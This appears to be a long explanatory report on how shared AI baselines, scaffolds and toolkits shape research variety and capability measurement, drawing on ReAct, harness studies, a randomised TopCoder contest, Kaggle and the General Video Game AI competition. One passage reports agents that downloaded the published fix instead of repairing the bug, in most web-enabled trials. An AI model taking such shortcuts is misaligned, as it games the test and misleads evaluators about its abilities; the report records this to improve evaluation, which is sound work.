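# How shared baseline toolkits shape which AI approaches get built and tested

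## What shared baselines are and how they could narrow research

In artificial intelligence research, a baseline is a ready-made method that comes with a task. Researchers use it as a starting point, a score to beat, or both. It is usually part of a toolkit, the shared software for the task: the interface, code libraries, sample agents and the test harness, which runs and scores each entry. Work on language models has added another shared component, the scaffold, which is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act.

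Each has a counterpart in a baking contest. The baseline is the recipe on the flour packet, which a beginner can follow and an experienced baker can try to beat. The toolkit is the contest kitchen, with its ovens, tins and scoring sheet. If a baker could only talk, and had to work by telephone, the scaffold would be the helper in the kitchen who follows instructions, describes the results and keeps the notes. The same baker will do better with a helper who mentions that the oven is smoking.

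Shared baselines save labour and make results comparable, but they may also narrow research. Researchers who all start from the same toolkit may try fewer kinds of approaches, a loss of variety called homogenization. A poor toolkit may also hide what an AI model can do.

### How a scaffold works

A language model by itself produces only text. To have it repair a program, someone must write code that gives the model the task and a list of tools. The code then runs any command in the model's reply, adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

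*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the simplest common scaffold, whose name is short for "reasoning and acting". At each step, an ordinary agent picks from a set A of actions that affect the world outside it. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. An action from L, called a "thought", changes nothing outside the agent and brings back no observation, but it joins the context that the model reads at the next step. A cook has a similar thought when he notices that there is no salt and decides to use soy sauce.

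In the paper that introduced ReAct, Yao and colleagues found that the scaffold improved results on one task and slightly lowered them on another. The model could take three actions on Wikipedia: open a page and read its first five sentences, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. On a fact-checking test, it scored 60.9% with ReAct and 56.3% when it reasoned without tools. On questions that require several facts, it scored 27.4% with ReAct and 29.4% without tools. In a sample of failures on these questions, the researchers attributed 47% of ReAct's to faulty reasoning, including runs stuck repeating the same steps, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. They suggest that ReAct's fixed alternation between reasoning and acting made the model's reasoning less flexible.

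Later scaffolds, which many researchers call harnesses, differ mostly in how much they add to this loop. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three of them. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, a long set of standing instructions, and automatic shortening of the conversation when it grows too big. ReAct has meanwhile become a baseline itself. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested models on assistant tasks using a software library that comes with a ReAct agent as the default.

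### Copying, interface and comparison

A shared starting point can influence research in three ways. The first is by encouraging copying, since someone who changes one part of a working sample agent can get a score quickly, while someone with a different design must first build everything that agent already does. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) argue that this effect compounds. Researchers always choose between exploring new methods and exploiting known ones, and each decision to exploit makes exploiting easier the next time, because it adds code, skill and published results to the favoured method. Researchers can only find out whether a rival method is better by investing a similar amount in it. The paper's argument is about incentives, and it doesn't estimate how many ideas researchers have dropped for this reason.

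A toolkit's interface can also narrow research, because it makes some methods easy and others impossible, whoever writes the code. A test harness that accepts one submission per task, for example, rules out every method that learns from scored attempts. Programming languages can have the same effect. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) describes ideas winning because the available software fits them, and gives the example of LISP and Prolog, which suited logic-based AI but made neural networks cumbersome to write.

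Interfaces constrain models as well as researchers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found 55 runs that ended because the scaffold OpenHands stops an agent after repeated identical errors. In 48 of them, the model Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command with a missing part. On one task, Kimi had completed its design but sent the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands ended the run before it had written any code. The same design passed under two other scaffolds.

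The last route is comparison, where the supplied score defines success. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a benchmark as a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, the problem is recognising handwritten digits and the metric is accuracy. Other strengths, such as being easy to explain, don't raise a method's rank on that leaderboard. The choice of benchmark tasks can also significantly change which algorithm looks best, as Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Benchmark Lottery*.

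Another problem is that a weak baseline makes new methods look better than they are. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite metric learning, which trains models to judge how similar two items are. Researchers in that field reported improvements for over a decade, but very little of the progress remained after accounting for increased computing power.

These routes can operate separately. A researcher who writes all their own code avoids copying but still has to work through the interface, and one who also builds a new interface may still need a good score on the usual leaderboard. Addressing one route, for example by withholding the sample code, may therefore not affect the others.

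### Fewer approaches or worse results

A field that tries fewer approaches does not necessarily end up with worse ones. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace how the US government steered AI towards benchmarks in the 1980s, after open-ended research had disappointed its funders. They argue that benchmarks brought the field's most dramatic progress but also discouraged work on anything except ever-larger deep learning models. If they are right, variety fell while the best scores rose. Their history cannot establish how much benchmarks contributed to either change, because cheap computing power and large datasets arrived in the same period and favoured the same methods.

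One AI agent can also try a much wider variety of analyses than another and still reach a similar answer. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each analyse the same survey data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code ran 1,058 statistical models and Codex ran 359, but both agents' estimates were broadly in line with those of human research teams.

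Suppose researchers try k distinct approaches, and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Ten approaches at 10% each give a 65% chance. If a shared toolkit cuts the number to three and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 27%. But if the people who would have worked on the other seven improve the remaining three instead, and each reaches 30%, the chance is 66%. In this example, the shared effort has to roughly triple each approach's chance of success to make up for the narrowing.

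Independence is a strong assumption, and it seems least safe for approaches that grew from one toolkit. Suppose all three depend on a common design choice that has a 50% chance of being right. Each approach succeeds 60% of the time if that choice is right and never if it is wrong. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success drops from 66% to 47%, and refining the approaches cannot raise it above 50%. Narrowing can therefore do no harm or a great deal of harm, depending on how much the pooled effort helps and whether the surviving approaches would fail together.

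The calculation counts only the best result. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that variety also matters because scientists trust a finding more when several different methods agree on it, and a field with one method loses that check even if its scores are excellent. They also cite theoretical work in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beats a group of individually better ones, but acknowledge that this result depends on particular assumptions and that real experts can still do better than a diverse group without expertise.

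### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, by better prompts, tools, scaffolds, larger budgets or further training. For scaffolds, the loss from doing this badly has a simple definition. The elicitation gap of model m under scaffold s is the highest score of m over the available scaffolds, minus its score under s:

gap(m, s) = max over s′ in S of score(m, s′) − score(m, s)

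Here S is the set of available scaffolds. The gap is zero for the best scaffold in S and positive for any that scores lower. Li and colleagues ran two leading models under five scaffolds each on 63 difficult command-line tasks, which gives these values:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5: score (%) | Gap (points) | GPT-6 Astra: score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 0 | 49.2 | 11.1 |
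| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 15.9 | 54.0 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 22.2 | 52.4 | 7.9 |
| PI | 30.2 | 27.0 | 60.3 | 0 |
| The model maker's own | 49.2 | 7.9 | 55.6 | 4.8 |

Someone who tested both models only in OpenHands would rank Claude first by 8 points. In PI, GPT leads by 30.

The gap reflects only the scaffolds in S, so a better one that nobody has written yet does not count, and a measured gap of zero may only mean that every scaffold in S was poor. Luck also inflates the maximum. Suppose three scaffolds are equally good and each score has random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about what Liu and Han cite for repeated runs of one set-up on a standard coding benchmark. The best score would still beat the worst by about 2.5 points on average.

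Liu and Han compared switching scaffolds with rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. On 45 hard coding tasks, each changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Small samples make it harder to tell scaffold effects from run-to-run variation. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), ReAct came last of four scaffolds for all three models on 15 customer-service tasks. The choice of scaffold moved a model's score by up to 27 points, but rerunning one model in the same scaffold moved its score by 13. Some gaps are probably real, though. Over 445 tasks, Liu and Han found that one model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, and the deficit was associated with replies that hit the length limit and that OpenCode did not continue.

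### Why a failure says less than a success

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with a different scaffold or further training, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best set-up.

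Failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability when elicitation is poor, and becomes stronger evidence as elicitation improves. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it. Under a mediocre scaffold, a model with the ability passes the test 40% of the time, and a model without it passes 2% of the time by luck. A pass should raise the evaluator's confidence that the model has the ability from 50% to 95%, but a failure should lower it only to 38%. If the scaffold were good enough for a model with the ability to pass 95% of the time, a failure would lower the evaluator's confidence to 5%.

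Psychologists make a similar distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity is expressed on a given occasion. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls the mistake of treating every failed test as a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight".

Barnett and Thiergart slightly overstate the case when they call a success conclusive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that one passed test does not establish a capacity either, and Liu and Han found an example. When they gave agents web access, the agents downloaded the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs. A success is strong evidence once the tester has ruled out such shortcuts.

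Published claims often leave out which set-up was tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in papers evaluating language models draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Readers can then conclude that AI cannot do a task when only one small model, without tools, failed at it.

### Evidence that would show an effect

The clearest evidence that a baseline narrows research would come from an experiment that randomly assigned some people to receive the sample code and others to work without it. One programming contest did this with access to competitors' solutions. Without random assignment, the people who use a sample agent may be the beginners, and a comparison could not separate the effect of the code from that of inexperience.

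Data on code ancestry is easier to collect. It can show that many entries are forks, meaning programs made by copying and changing an existing one, but not what their authors would have done without a program to copy. Some might have built something original, and others might never have entered.

The natural test of whether a scaffold hides some of a model's ability is to run the same model on the same tasks under several scaffolds, repeating each model-scaffold pairing to measure how much of the difference is due to chance. This isolates the scaffold's effect well, but it does not show whether researchers have stopped trying other designs. Finding that out requires a record of what they built.

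## A randomised contest in which some programmers could see each other's code

*“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports on a programming contest in which only some participants, chosen at random, could read competitors' code. The contest ran for two weeks on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems for prizes. It offered $6,000 in total and attracted 733 people, a little under half of them professionals and the rest students.

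The problem came from Harvard Medical School and concerned the genes for antibodies. A cell assembles each of these genes from three shorter segments, and biologists who read the finished sequence want to know which segments went into it. This is hard because letters are added and lost where the segments join, and mutations change others. Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues (2013) restated the problem without the biology so that any programmer could take part, as they explain in *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*. Each program received 100,000 strings of letters, each built from one string in set A, one in set B and one in set C, and had to identify the three originals. An automatic test scored the program on accuracy and speed.

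### Three rules on sharing

Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the contestants by TopCoder skill rating, took them three at a time from the top, and randomly assigned one to each of three groups. The groups had 244 or 245 people each and were similar in overall skill.

In the closed group, contestants could see each other's scores and rankings, but not each other's code until the contest ended. In the open group, anyone could read every submission and its score as soon as it was sent in. The mixed group followed the closed rule for the first week and the open rule for the second, when all the code from the first week became visible. The groups therefore differed in their opportunity to copy code but had the same interface and target.

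The prizes differed too. In the closed group, the top five programmers shared $1,000 each week, with $500 for the winner. In the open group, the top five shared $500, with $250 for the winner, and another $500 went to the people whose earlier code the top five said they had used. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the visible code, the split prizes or both.

### Counting approaches

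To measure variety, three computer science researchers read all 654 submissions and identified ten basic techniques. These included sliding one string along another and counting the mismatches, calculating how many edits would turn one string into the other, and using processor instructions that handle up to 16 characters at once. The researchers recorded each program as a row of ten digits, with a 1 for every technique it used and a 0 for the others, and counted each distinct row as a distinct approach.

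This measure makes the groups easy to compare, but it treats all ten techniques alike. Adding the processor instructions to an otherwise unchanged program counts as a new approach, just as replacing the whole method does. The published totals also differ. Boudreau and Lakhani give 56 approaches for the whole contest in one place and 54 in another, while Lakhani and colleagues count 89 in the same submissions. Small differences in the number of approaches therefore deserve little weight.

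### Less variety and a better winner

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile score | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group produced the best program with less than a third of the closed group's submissions. Of the 33 people in the open group who submitted code, 30 also read other people's code, and they opened 34 programs each on average. Their scores tended to rise together, close to the leading score. In the closed group, scores rose and fell with little connection to one another, and Boudreau and Lakhani conclude that people there spent considerable effort on weaker approaches.

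The gain went to the strongest programs. The 90th percentile doubled, but the median was slightly lower than in the closed group. In *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results*, a working paper on the same contest, Boudreau and Lakhani (2013) report that openness raised average performance, and the strongest programs must account for that increase. Only 33 people submitted, so the 90th percentile reflects three or four programs, some of which may have shared much of their code.

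Openness also seems to have reduced effort. People who submitted code reported working an average of 10 hours in the open group and 14 in the closed group, though only 60% answered the question. About 14% of the open group submitted anything, compared with 19% of the closed group. Boudreau and Lakhani call this difference significant and say the estimate becomes more precise after adjusting for skill. A standard test on the raw numbers is less conclusive, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine.

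The open group tried 30% fewer approaches, but it also had 28% fewer people submitting, and both groups tried just under 0.6 approaches per person. The drop in variety might therefore have come mostly from having fewer people. Boudreau and Lakhani accept that they cannot rule this out, but they argue that people in a smaller group should overlap less by chance, so the open group should have had more approaches per person if everyone had chosen independently.

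Boudreau and Lakhani's measure of concentration gives better evidence of convergence. Two submissions picked at random had about a 15% chance of using the same approach in the open group and about a 10% chance in the closed group. Each person in the open group also tried slightly fewer approaches, 1.67 on average compared with 1.96. They add that every open submission used an approach from the top half of the list, when approaches are ranked by the best score any program achieved with them. This is partly circular, because an approach moves up the list when many people copy and polish it.

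The biggest weakness is that each rule was tried only once. People in the open group influenced each other, so their results are not independent, and one excellent early program could have raised the scores of everyone who copied it. The mixed group provides some evidence that the rules mattered, because it fell between the other two on entry, submissions, approaches and best score. But if the rules had made no difference, it would still have come in the middle on any one of these measures a third of the time, and the measures are likely to be correlated.

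### When secrecy might do better

This problem suited copying. Workable methods already existed. MegaBLAST, a general tool from the US National Institutes of Health, identified 72% of the segments correctly, and a program written for this task identified 77%. The best contest entries reached 80%, which is close to the maximum because some sequences no longer contain enough information to identify their segments. Much of the remaining improvement was in speed. The three fastest entries processed a million sequences in 16 seconds, while MegaBLAST took more than four hours.

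Lakhani and colleagues also found that programs combining more of the techniques tended to score higher, so a contestant who saw a useful technique in a rival's code could often add it to their own.

Copying would be riskier if the best approach looked bad at first. Suppose approach A scores 40 after a day's work but can never exceed 60, while approach B scores 20 after a day and could eventually reach 100. In an open contest, the people working on B can see that A is ahead and copy it, and then nobody discovers what B could do. In a closed contest, some of them may persist because they have no better code to switch to. Boudreau and Lakhani use the example of aircraft landing gear to show how several approaches can compete for years. Designers pursued at least four kinds in parallel before retractable gear became standard.

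They suggest early disclosure for problems whose best approach is well known, and late disclosure where wide experimentation is more valuable. In the earlier calculation with k approaches, early disclosure may raise each approach's chance of success but reduce the number of approaches and make them more likely to fail together. The experiment did not include a problem with no good approach, so the reversal remains a prediction. Some related evidence comes from other TopCoder contests, where Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani found, in *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type*, that adding competitors broadens the search but often reduces effort, and that the importance of each effect depends on the problem.

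### Voluntary sharing on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts contests in predictive modelling, lets contestants choose whether to publish their code during a contest. Tausczik and Wang (2017), in *To Share, or Not to Share?*, studied 25 of its contests and found that 10% of participants shared code. People who were doing well, but not best, were the most likely to share. In the second half of a contest, about 8% of those between the 80th and 90th percentiles published code, compared with about 4% of those in the top 0.5%, who had the most to lose.

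Tausczik and Wang did not find that best scores improved more in contests with more sharing. They suspect that this differs from the TopCoder result because TopCoder's open rule revealed the best code automatically, while Kaggle's leaders could keep theirs secret. But they had only 24 contests to compare, and the standard error was nearly twice the estimate, so they could easily have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

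The data on forks bear more directly on homogenization. Contestants were more likely to fork code that resembled programs from earlier contests, and less likely to fork unusual code. Many of their changes were small, such as adjusting a model's settings. Familiar programs may have been forked more because they were better. The comparison adjusts for other users' votes, but votes are an imperfect measure of quality.

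Hou, Chen and Gu (2021) examined how sharing affects strong and weak contestants in *Does Exposure to Shared Solutions Lead to Better Outcomes?* Doubling the number of shared programs was associated with first submissions that scored about 0.07 standard deviations higher. The estimate was 0.08 for weak first submissions and 0.06 for strong ones, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in each figure.

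The contrast was sharper later in a contest. Hou and colleagues treated contestants' votes for shared programs as a sign that they had used them, and found that contestants with lower scores gained more. Their equation implies that the benefit disappears for people about 0.2 standard deviations above average and becomes a loss for anyone stronger. It assumes that the benefit falls in a straight line as scores rise, so the exact point where it reaches zero is not reliable. One explanation they offer is fixation, in which people who have seen a solution find it harder to think of a different one.

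They also measured how sharing changes the value of having many teams work in parallel. Across 91 contests, both more teams and more shared programs went with a higher best score the following week, but each reduced the benefit of the other. If K is the number of shared programs, the estimated effect of additional teams was:

effect of teams = 0.426 − 0.067 × ln(K + 1)

With no sharing, the effect of extra teams on the best score is 0.426. With 250 shared programs, about the average, it falls to 0.05, roughly an eighth as large. In these estimates, the benefit of sharing code more than offsets this reduction, even with 8,500 teams, the size of the largest contest in the data.

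None of these contestants received access to shared code at random. Hou and colleagues compared each contest or team with itself at different times, which removes the influence of anything fixed, such as a contest's difficulty, but not of things that change over time. Someone who becomes more serious about a contest in its third week may read more shared code and also work harder, and the effect of the extra work could be mistaken for an effect of the code. Kaggle's public data also doesn't show who read which program, whereas TopCoder recorded every program that a contestant opened. The TopCoder experiment was randomised, but it ran only one contest under each rule, while the Kaggle studies cover many contests.

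Bönisch and Losaria (2025) found in *Kaggle Chronicles* that the software packages used in Kaggle's public code have become more diverse each year, even after years of open sharing, although about 95% of the programs are in Python. Packages are only a rough guide to approaches, since two people can use different packages to build the same kind of model. Kaggle has also gained users and new kinds of problems, which would add variety with or without sharing.

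### From contests to AI research

The TopCoder contest was much more like a benchmark than an open research field. Everyone worked on one problem for two weeks and could see from an automatic test whether each change had helped. AI researchers choose their own problems, disagree about what counts as progress and may wait years to learn whether an idea works. This longer timescale could make them more or less likely to stay with a popular method. It gives them time to exhaust the method and return to neglected ones, but it also lets the code, skill and published results that Fishman and Hancox-Li describe build up around it. The contest was too short to measure that build-up.

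A rival's code also differs from an organiser's baseline. TopCoder's open rule let competitors take a programmer's work immediately, and it halved the first prize. A sample agent saves entrants effort and takes nothing from them, so it should attract people rather than deter them. The fall in approaches on TopCoder closely matched the fall in people submitting, so the 30% figure is a poor estimate of how much a baseline would narrow research. A baseline could increase the number of approaches if enough of the extra entrants changed it substantially. The tendency to gather around visible, working code seems more likely to carry over to baselines. Contests that make entrants publish their programs, as in StarCraft, are closer to TopCoder's open rule.

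Baselines also reach people earlier than the contest's shared code did, and they offer less choice. The first people to submit in the open group had to start from their own ideas, while later ones could compare dozens of scored programs and copy the best. Someone who receives a baseline sees one program before trying anything, and that program may be mediocre. *Winning by Learning?* (Jin, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that shared knowledge improved contestants' performance only when it was high-quality or gave other people a lot to build on. A weak baseline might therefore narrow the search without raising scores nearly as much as sharing did in the open group.

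## Sample agents in the General Video Game AI competition

The General Video Game AI competition tests whether one program can play many arcade games that its author has never seen. It gives more direct evidence about baselines because every entrant received working sample agents before writing anything. *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition*, by Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues, describes the first edition and every agent in it.

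The organisers wrote 30 games in which a character moves around a grid, collecting things, dodging enemies or pushing boxes. They published ten for practice. Another ten stayed on the contest's server, where entrants could test their agents and see the scores but not the games. The last ten remained secret and decided the ranking. Each agent played each secret game 50 times. For each game, the organisers ranked the agents mainly by wins and awarded points as in Formula 1 racing, from 25 for first place down to 1 for tenth.

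An agent receives the position of every object and a list of possible moves, but not the rules. It has 40 milliseconds to choose each move. If it takes longer than that, its character does nothing that turn, and if it takes more than 50 milliseconds, it forfeits the game. The agent can find out what a move does by using a forward model, which simulates moves on a copy of the game.

The four sample agents showed entrants how to use this interface. One moved at random. Another simulated each possible move once and picked the best. A third used a genetic algorithm, which kept a small population of move sequences, compared two at a time, and altered the worse one by changing it randomly and copying in parts of the better one. The strongest used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a planning method that simulates many sequences of moves, focusing on those that score well.

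### How the sample MCTS agent chose a move

MCTS builds a tree that starts from the current position and branches at each possible move. Soemers, Sironi and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing*, describe four steps, which the agent repeats until its time runs out:

1. Selection: the agent follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position where it has not yet tried every move.
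2. Expansion: it tries a new move there and adds the result to the tree.
3. Play-out: it continues with random moves. The sample stopped ten moves after the current position, because it could rarely reach the end of a game in the time available.
4. Backpropagation: it scores the final position and adds that score to the record of every move that led there.

The score was the number of points in the game, plus ten million for a win or minus ten million for a loss. During selection, the agent chose the move i with the highest value of:

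Q(i) + C × √(ln n / n(i))

Q(i) is the average score after move i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. n(i) is the number of times the agent has tried move i, and n is the number of times it has visited the position. The constant C controls how much the agent explores, and the sample agent set it to √2. Suppose that after 30 simulations the agent has tried moving left 12 times, with an average of 0.6, and moving right 3 times, with an average of 0.4. Left is worth 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35 and right is worth 0.4 + 1.51 = 1.91, so the agent tries right next, even though right has done worse so far. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

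Nelson reports in *Investigating Vanilla MCTS Scaling on the GVG-AI Game Corpus* that the agent could run about 30 simulations in 40 milliseconds. In a game with five possible moves, that is just enough to try each first move once and each sequence of two moves once. The agent relied on random play to look any further ahead.

The 2014 sample agent also handled chance badly. When it added a position to its search tree, it stored one simulated outcome and kept reusing it. If a wandering monster stepped aside in that simulation, the agent planned as if the monster would always step aside.

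### What the 2014 entrants built

The final table ranked 14 submitted agents and 4 sample agents. The sample MCTS agent came third, winning 158 of 500 games.

At least five submissions used sample code, if one counts only those that Perez and colleagues describe as versions of a named sample agent or as running one:

| Submission | Rank | Use of sample code | Wins (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmokin | 4 | Looks for a path to a goal, then switches to the sample MCTS agent if it finds none | 127 |
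| Normal MCTS | 5 | Adds a term to the sample's selection formula | 102 |
| TESTGAG | 8 | Gives the sample genetic algorithm a new way to score positions | 68 |
| Yraid | 9 | Adds learning about harmful and helpful objects to the sample genetic algorithm | 93 |
| MnMCTS | 11 | Adds a learned model that guides the sample's tree search | 109 |

Two other cases are doubtful. MMbot used MCTS, but its description does not mention the sample. The agent levis501 scored positions the same way as the samples but had its own two-move search. Including both would raise the count from five to seven, or half the submissions. Excluding Shmokin, which used the sample only as a fallback, would lower it to four. The descriptions are only a few lines long, so they could also leave out that an agent began as a sample and was mostly rewritten.

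The other submissions were varied. One learned the value of each move during play, and another used hand-written rules to choose between two search methods. A third pressed the "use" button on every turn in every game and finished 15th, ahead of one of the sample agents.

None of the modified versions of the sample MCTS agent earned more points than the original, on the secret games or on either of the other two sets. Perez and colleagues suggest that adding knowledge about particular kinds of games may not help across many games, but they find it hard to explain why the changes also failed on the practice games, which entrants could study. The additions may have taken too much time from an agent that could run only 30 simulations to begin with. Both versions of the genetic algorithm finished above their original, although TESTGAG won fewer games than the original did.

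In TopCoder's open group, people could copy the leading program, and their scores tended to rise towards the leader's. In the General Video Game AI competition, entrants who modified a sample agent started with a program that had obvious weaknesses, and they mostly failed to fix them. These entrants may have been less experienced or had less time than the others, so their results don't show that starting from a sample made anyone's agent worse.

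The two agents that beat the sample had their own code but used related ideas. Adrien Couëtoux's OLETS came first with 256 wins. It replaced random play-outs with an immediate score for each new position. It also stored sequences of moves but not the positions they led to. Each time it revisited a sequence, it simulated the moves again, so its estimates accounted for different chance events. JinJerry came second with 216 wins. It looked one move ahead, continued with random moves, and scored the results with a hand-written formula that rewarded exploring new squares.

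Whether OLETS counts as a different approach depends on how broadly one defines MCTS. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a survey by the organisers, describes it as a version of MCTS without play-outs. By that definition, the winner improved the dominant method by removing one of its standard parts. The removal hurt its performance in Camel Race, a game on the server where an agent gets no reward until it reaches the finish. OLETS could not search that far ahead and earned no points.

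### What other designs could do

Geffner and Geffner (2015), in *Width-Based Planning for General Video-Game Playing*, tried Iterated Width, which came from a different branch of AI and was designed for planning problems such as stacking blocks in a given order. It examines positions in order of how many moves they take to reach, but keeps a new position only if it makes some fact true for the first time in the search, such as "there is an enemy in this square". If the character steps left and then back again, no new fact has become true, so the search drops that line of moves.

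This makes the search much smaller. A grid with 100 squares and 10 types of object has at most 1,800 such facts, including the direction the character is facing, so the search expands at most 1,800 positions. As a safety check, Geffner and Geffner's agent also simulated every move ten times before each search and kept only the moves that killed the character least often.

They compared this agent with the sample MCTS agent and with an ordinary breadth-first search, which also examines positions in order of distance but does not require anything new. The breadth-first search had the same safety check. Combining their results for the first two sets of games gives these win rates:

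| Games | Agent | 40 ms | 300 ms | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two sets (20 games) | Sample MCTS | 31% | 36% | 37% |
| | Breadth-first search | 42% | 44% | 44% |
| | Iterated Width | 50% | 68% | 75% |
| Third set (10 games, mostly puzzles) | Sample MCTS | 20% | 23% | 24% |
| | Breadth-first search | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| | Iterated Width | 18% | 18% | 18% |

The safety check could explain part of the lead over MCTS on the first 20 games, but probably not much of it. When Soemers and colleagues added a similar check to their own MCTS agent, it delayed many losses without increasing wins.

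The choice of games seems to matter more. Soemers and colleagues tested Iterated Width on 60 games under the contest's time limit. On the 30 games that Geffner and Geffner had not used, it won 27%, and a later version of the sample MCTS agent won 26%. Over all 60 games, Iterated Width won 33.6% and the sample agent won 26.5%. YBCriber, a 2015 edition winner built on Iterated Width, won 52.4%. Most of YBCriber's advantage over the sample agent must have come from its other features, or from how they interacted with the search.

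The most successful agent, YOLOBOT, switched between methods. It won four of the eight single-player editions held between 2014 and 2018. *Informed Hybrid Game Tree Search* (Joppen, Moneke and colleagues, 2016) explains that YOLOBOT begins every game with a search that works only without random events. The character stands still while the search continues over many turns, which gives the agent far more than 40 milliseconds to find a solution. If YOLOBOT notices a random event, or has used three-quarters of the game's turns without finding a good solution, it changes to MCTS.

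YOLOBOT's MCTS was also very different from the sample's. It learned what happened when the character touched each type of object, chose a promising object as a target, and directed most play-out moves towards it. When a play-out ended in a loss, YOLOBOT tried up to four other final moves before recording the result, so that one bad random move wouldn't make a good plan look fatal.

Soemers and colleagues improved MCTS itself. Their basic version won 31.0% of games, 4.5 percentage points more than the sample agent, mainly through small changes such as exploring less and using the one second of preparation time that each agent gets before a game. Eight further improvements together raised the win rate to 48.4%. The most useful one learned which objects changed the score and rewarded the agent for moving towards the good ones. Added to a basic agent with the safety check, it raised the win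 rate from 30.0% to 36.1%. Another used the novelty test from Iterated Width to skip redundant moves, which raised the win rate to 33.0%.

The sample therefore greatly understated what MCTS could do, since a modified MCTS agent won almost twice as many games under the same rules. The 2014 entrants may not have had enough time to find these changes, as Perez and colleagues say the entrants had only a few months. The novelty test, an idea from a rival method, made MCTS stronger, which is a benefit of variety that counting approaches doesn't capture.

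### More simulations for the same agent

The sample MCTS agent's low win rate could have been due to the 40-millisecond limit. Nelson tested this because he worried that the contest might become too easy once computers were faster. He ran the agent on 62 games, starting with one simulation per move and doubling up to 1,024, about 30 times what the contest allowed. He counted simulations instead of milliseconds so that the computer's speed would not affect the results.

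The agent won about 22% of games at contest speed and about 26% with 256 simulations. Doubling the simulations further brought no improvement. Nelson's test included 1,550 games at 1,024 simulations, which gives a sampling error of around one percentage point, so the rise is probably real, but it is small for so much extra computing.

Extra simulations made the agent better at surviving. With the largest budgets, it lost only 22% of games before time ran out. In most of the rest, it stayed alive but failed to reach the goal, which usually counts as a loss. One of Nelson's reviewers pointed out that surviving is an achievement in Pac-Man but not in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where anyone can get the boxes stuck and then wait for time to run out.

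Nelson suggests that winning often takes a longer plan than avoiding an enemy does. The agent looked only ten moves ahead however many simulations it ran, so extra computing time improved its estimates of the near future but didn't let it look further ahead. Longer play-outs might have used the extra time better, but Nelson changed only the computing time. He also stopped each game after 1,000 turns, half the contest's limit, which may have prevented some late wins.

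Geffner and Geffner found that a different design could benefit from more time. On their first 20 games, the sample MCTS agent gained 6 points when its time budget rose from 40 milliseconds to one second, while Iterated Width gained 25, but Iterated Width gained nothing on the puzzles. A plateau like Nelson's depends on the agent and the games, and a larger budget can have very different effects elsewhere, including in hacking tests of language-model agents. An evaluator who had only the sample MCTS agent could have given it 30 times more computing and still wrongly concluded that no program could win more than about a quarter of these games.

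### A contest without the forward model

All these planning agents depended on the forward model. In 2017, the organisers added a learning track without one, so agents had to learn from playing the games. This change to the interface ruled out MCTS, the contest's most popular method, because it cannot run without a simulator.

Few people entered. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report four submissions in 2017 and two in 2018, both from the same group. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing*, report on the later editions:

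| Edition | Submissions | Rank of the random sample agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 3rd |
| 2019, first contest | 2 | 2nd |
| 2019, second contest | 3 | 1st |
| 2020 | 5 | 2nd |
| 2021 | 0 | Not ranked |

The random agent came third in 2018, but this was last place because the organisers ranked only three agents. In the second 2019 contest, the scoring system helped it come first with 9 wins in 180 games, even though the agent in second place had 20.

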